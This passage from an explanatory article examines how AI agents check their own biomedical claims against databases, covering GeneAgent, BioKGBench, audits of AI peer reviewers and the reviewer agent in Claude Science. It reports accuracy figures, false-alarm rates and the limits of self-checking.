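In another case, the reference name was "androgen response" and the draft name was "prostate cancer progression". The first check supported the draft. In the second check, the agent went through the paragraphs and couldn't fully verify that KLK2 and KLK3 are well-known markers of prostate cancer, so it changed the name to "Cytoplasmic Protein Interaction and Regulation". KLK3 codes for prostate-specific antigen, which the standard blood test for prostate cancer measures.

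The agent also accepted a wrong name. GPT-4 proposed the name "catecholamine biosynthesis" for three genes involved in the response to pyrethroid insecticides. Two of the genes belong to related pathways. The agent noted that the third, SCN2B, didn't appear to, but still labelled the claim supported.

### The gain over GPT-4 alone

Wang and colleagues compared GeneAgent with the same version of GPT-4 without the checking steps. They tested both on 1,106 gene sets: 1,000 from the Gene Ontology, 50 from NeST (a map of protein groups in cancer) and 56 from MSigDB, a large collection of gene sets. They used the text model MedCPT to score how similar each generated gene-set name was to the reference name.

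| Measure | GPT-4 alone | GeneAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, Gene Ontology | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| Average similarity, NeST | 0.708 | 0.761 |
| Average similarity, MSigDB | 0.722 | 0.736 |
| Names with similarity above 0.7 | 545 | 614 |
| Names with similarity above 0.9 | 104 | 170 |
| Names with similarity of 1 | 3 | 15 |

The average across all the sets rose only slightly, from 0.691 to 0.709, but the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00003). The share of names that were nearly exact rose more noticeably, from 9% to 15%.

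Many of the other names were too broad. Of the 402 Gene Ontology sets whose names scored between 0.7 and 0.9, 303 had names closer to a more general term than to the correct one.

Some of the databases contain the gene sets used in the test, so the agent could have looked up the answers. Wang and colleagues therefore removed g:Profiler when they tested Gene Ontology sets, and removed Enrichr's MSigDB collection when they tested MSigDB sets. This stopped the agent from looking up the reference name at its source, although other databases may describe the same process in similar words.

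Two further tests are less convincing because GeneAgent could probably look up the expected answers. In one, GPT-4 listed processes for the MSigDB sets, and 80.7% of its terms matched g:Profiler's results when it could read GeneAgent's verification reports, compared with 56.0% when it had no background text. But GeneAgent could query g:Profiler for those sets, so the reports may have contained the expected terms. The other test used seven gene sets from mouse melanoma cells, and GeneAgent named two of them exactly. The reference names came from a KEGG analysis, and KEGG is among GeneAgent's databases. The researchers describe masking only the Gene Ontology and MSigDB.

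Comparisons by other groups suggest that the gain is real but modest. In *BRAINCELL-AID* (2025), models trained specifically to name gene sets beat GeneAgent by 14% and GPT-4 by 20% on a measure of shared words, so GeneAgent did slightly better than GPT-4. When Ross, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2026) reran GeneAgent on Gene Ontology sets for *SoftGene*, it scored 0.116 on a similar measure, below the 0.133 of a simple prompt and the 0.267 of their best trained system. They didn't test GeneAgent with its checking turned off, so their results are weak evidence about the value of the checks.

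### A returned report is not a correct verdict

GeneAgent produced 15,903 claims about the 1,106 sets. Wang and colleagues report that it "successfully verified" 99.6% of them, but this means only that the agent returned a verification report. The other 0.4% had no gene names to search for. The reports contained these verdicts:

| Verdict | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Supported | 84% |
| Refuted | 8% |
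| Partially supported | 1% |
| No clear decision | 7% |

The claims without full support appeared in 794 gene sets, and the agent revised its output for 703 of those sets, or 64% of all sets. The average similarity barely rose, so many of the revisions must have made little difference to the name or cancelled each other out.

Experts reviewed all 132 claims from ten randomly chosen NeST sets and judged 122 of the verdicts (92%) correct. With sampling error, the true share could be from about 87% to 96%, and the range is probably wider because verdicts on claims about the same genes tend to be right or wrong together. Refutations were also overrepresented in the sample, at 21% of verdicts compared with 8% overall. If all ten errors were among the sample's 28 refutations, more than a third of those refutations would be wrong.

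Also, the experts judged only whether the verdict followed from the evidence in the report, not whether each claim was true. By that standard, rejecting the EGFR name could count as correct, because the five terms in the reply didn't mention EGFR signalling. The 92% is good evidence that GPT-4 usually read the replies correctly, but it doesn't measure whether the agent queried the right database or received enough of the record.

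### When does checking improve an answer?

A check can spoil a correct statement as well as repair a wrong one. Let a be the share of draft statements that are right, d the share of wrong statements that the check flags, and f the share of right statements that it flags. If revision repairs a share r of the flagged wrong statements and spoils a share h of the flagged right ones, then:

accuracy after checking = a + (1 − a)·d·r − a·f·h

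Suppose the check flags 60% of wrong statements and 5% of right ones, and the agent then corrects half of the flagged wrong statements (r) and spoils half of the flagged right ones (h). A draft that is 90% accurate improves to 90.8%, but a draft that is 95% accurate falls to 94.1% because it has fewer errors to fix and more right statements that can be spoiled. A check that helped GPT-4 in 2023 could therefore make a stronger model's answers less accurate, unless the check also raised fewer false alarms.

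The calculation assumes that the checker has a fair chance of noticing each error, which is doubtful when one model both makes and checks the claims. NIH, the US health research agency that includes NCBI, says that GeneAgent independently compares its claims with expert-curated databases. The databases are independent of GPT-4, which is a real advantage over asking a model to reread its own answer. But GPT-4 still writes the claims and interprets the replies. If it misunderstands what a gene does, it may misread an ambiguous entry in the same way.

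The agent also can't check a statement it never wrote. For one set of 49 mouse genes, GeneAgent's name, "Cytosolic Ribosome", covered only 13 of them and left out the mitochondrial ribosomal genes. Every claim about those 13 genes could be true even though the name was wrong for the whole set.

Using a different model for the check would help less than one might expect. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, cites a panel of nine model judges from seven families whose shared errors made them worth about two independent votes. A standard formula gives a sense of how much overlap this implies. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth:

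n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3.

Vague claims are another problem because they are easy to support. "Cytoplasmic protein interaction" fits a huge number of genes, so a database will rarely contradict it. An agent that revises until nothing is refuted can produce a safer but less useful answer, as happened with the EGFR and androgen sets. A better check would also count how many other genes the name fits and reject a revision that is merely broader than the draft.

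The revision may also introduce an error. As *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) puts it, "A fix written to satisfy a reviewer is itself an unreviewed claim." GeneAgent partly deals with this by checking the name twice, but it doesn't check the final version it writes after the second check.

### BioKGBench and errors in the database

Self-verification also assumes that the database is right. *BioKGBench* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2024) instead tested whether agents could find errors in a database. It used part of the Clinical Knowledge Graph, which combines data from many biomedical databases and stores facts as links between entities, such as a protein and a disease. That part had about 485,000 entities and 19 million links.

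The graph held data copied from the original databases at one point in time, and those databases continued to change. If a database later deleted a protein entry because it was wrong or redundant, the copy stayed in the graph. An agent that found the same fact in the graph and in an old copy of its source might count one piece of evidence twice.

The benchmark has 225 checks of four kinds. The agent has to decide whether an entity still exists, whether one of its recorded details is right, whether a recorded link is sound, or whether the graph is missing a link. It compares the graph with UniProt, the protein-interaction database STRING or published papers, and answers "support" or "refute". Human annotators labelled 96 of the 225 "refute". The researchers put the checks together as a test, so this share doesn't estimate the graph's error rate.

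Their own agent, BKGAgent, had a leader that divided the work between one assistant for the graph and another for outside sources.

| Model | Correct, checked against databases | Correct, checked against papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64.5% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.1% | 41.5% |

Random guessing would get 50% right, and always answering "support" would get 57%, so even GPT-4 was only slightly more accurate than methods that check nothing. When reading the graph for the database checks, Llama chose the right tool 96.9% of the time, compared with 65.0% for GPT-4. In many of Llama's failures, the right answer appeared in the log, but the agents kept exchanging messages and never returned it.

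These models are now old, and there seem to be no published results for current agents on the same task. Later work has mostly studied other questions. Ai and colleagues, for example, used databases as the answer key instead of checking them. Other researchers have used agents to look for errors in the papers themselves.

### Agents that look for errors in papers

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in real astrophysics and machine-learning papers and counted how many of the errors AI reviewers caught. Citation errors were the hardest to catch. Using a structured review procedure, the coding agent Claude Code caught 91.1% of numerical errors but only 26.7% of citation errors in one set of results, and 86.7% and 60.0% in another. Without the procedure, its overall detection rate was less than half as high. Torres (2026) points out in the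 newsletter *No. 034* that the choice of model also made a difference of about 50 percentage points.

A model with a high detection rate can also raise many false alarms. In *SciReview*, a benchmark for scientific review, GPT-5.4 found 62% of errors on average, the most of the three models tested. When a single false alarm disqualified a run, GPT-5.4's score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%.

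False alarms have already caused trouble outside benchmarks. In November 2026, a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that an astronomer who examined a few of them quickly found mistakes by the AI. The first item flagged a claim that simulations agreed with observations, which he considered perhaps generous but backed by evidence. We can't tell from a few examples how many of the 872 are wrong, but experts had to spend time checking them.

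Human checking is also an imperfect standard. The review on agent swarms cites a study in which 203 human reviewers found only about a third of ten major errors. In another study, an agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims, and a further check of the disagreements found mistakes by both.

### The reviewer in Claude Science

On 30 June 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Science, a commercial product that includes a reviewer agent (*Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available*, 2026). A coordinating agent connects to more than 60 scientific databases, and the reviewer agent checks its work for incorrect citations, untraceable numbers and figures that don't match their code.

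The documentation, Anthropic's *The reviewer*, explains what it does. The reviewer rereads Claude's recent responses, the approved plan, the saved files and the record of what ran. It then looks for mismatches, such as:

- a result that Claude reported although no calculation ran
- a value that contradicts the file it came from
- a DOI that leads to a different article
- a citation that doesn't support the claim.

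It runs automatically after responses on most paid plans, but users of the cheaper Pro plan have to turn it on.

These checks address some of the most common failures of database agents, including skipped lookups and ignored results. However, the reviewer compares claims with the log and doesn't rerun the analysis. If a database silently returns only part of a list, a count based on that part still matches the log, so the reviewer would probably accept it unless something else in the log revealed the gap. The reviewer also doesn't judge whether the method suited the research question.

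Claude also decides whether to correct the work or explain why a finding doesn't apply, whereas PRAXIS's reviewer gate requires the system to act before it continues. The user can read the finding, the evidence and the reviewer's reasoning, so they can still see a warning that Claude wrongly dismissed.

The writer and the reviewer may well share errors. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workbench for the lab* (2026) reports that Claude Science runs Claude models that were already on sale, including Opus 4.8.

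Neither the announcement nor the documentation gives the reviewer's detection or false positive rate, and no outside group appears to have published a test of it. The available evidence comes from early users. In Mackenzie's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Stephen Francis of the University of California, San Francisco, says a button for rechecking the AI's output noticeably improved accuracy. Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute, who used the product to write literature reviews, says it still made occasional mistakes and his team had to check the reviews carefully.

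Anthropic or an outside group could test how well the reviewer catches errors by planting some in finished sessions, as Zubeldia and colleagues did with papers. Some of these errors should be incomplete database replies that Claude reports accurately, since the reviewer is least likely to catch those by comparing Claude's report with the record.
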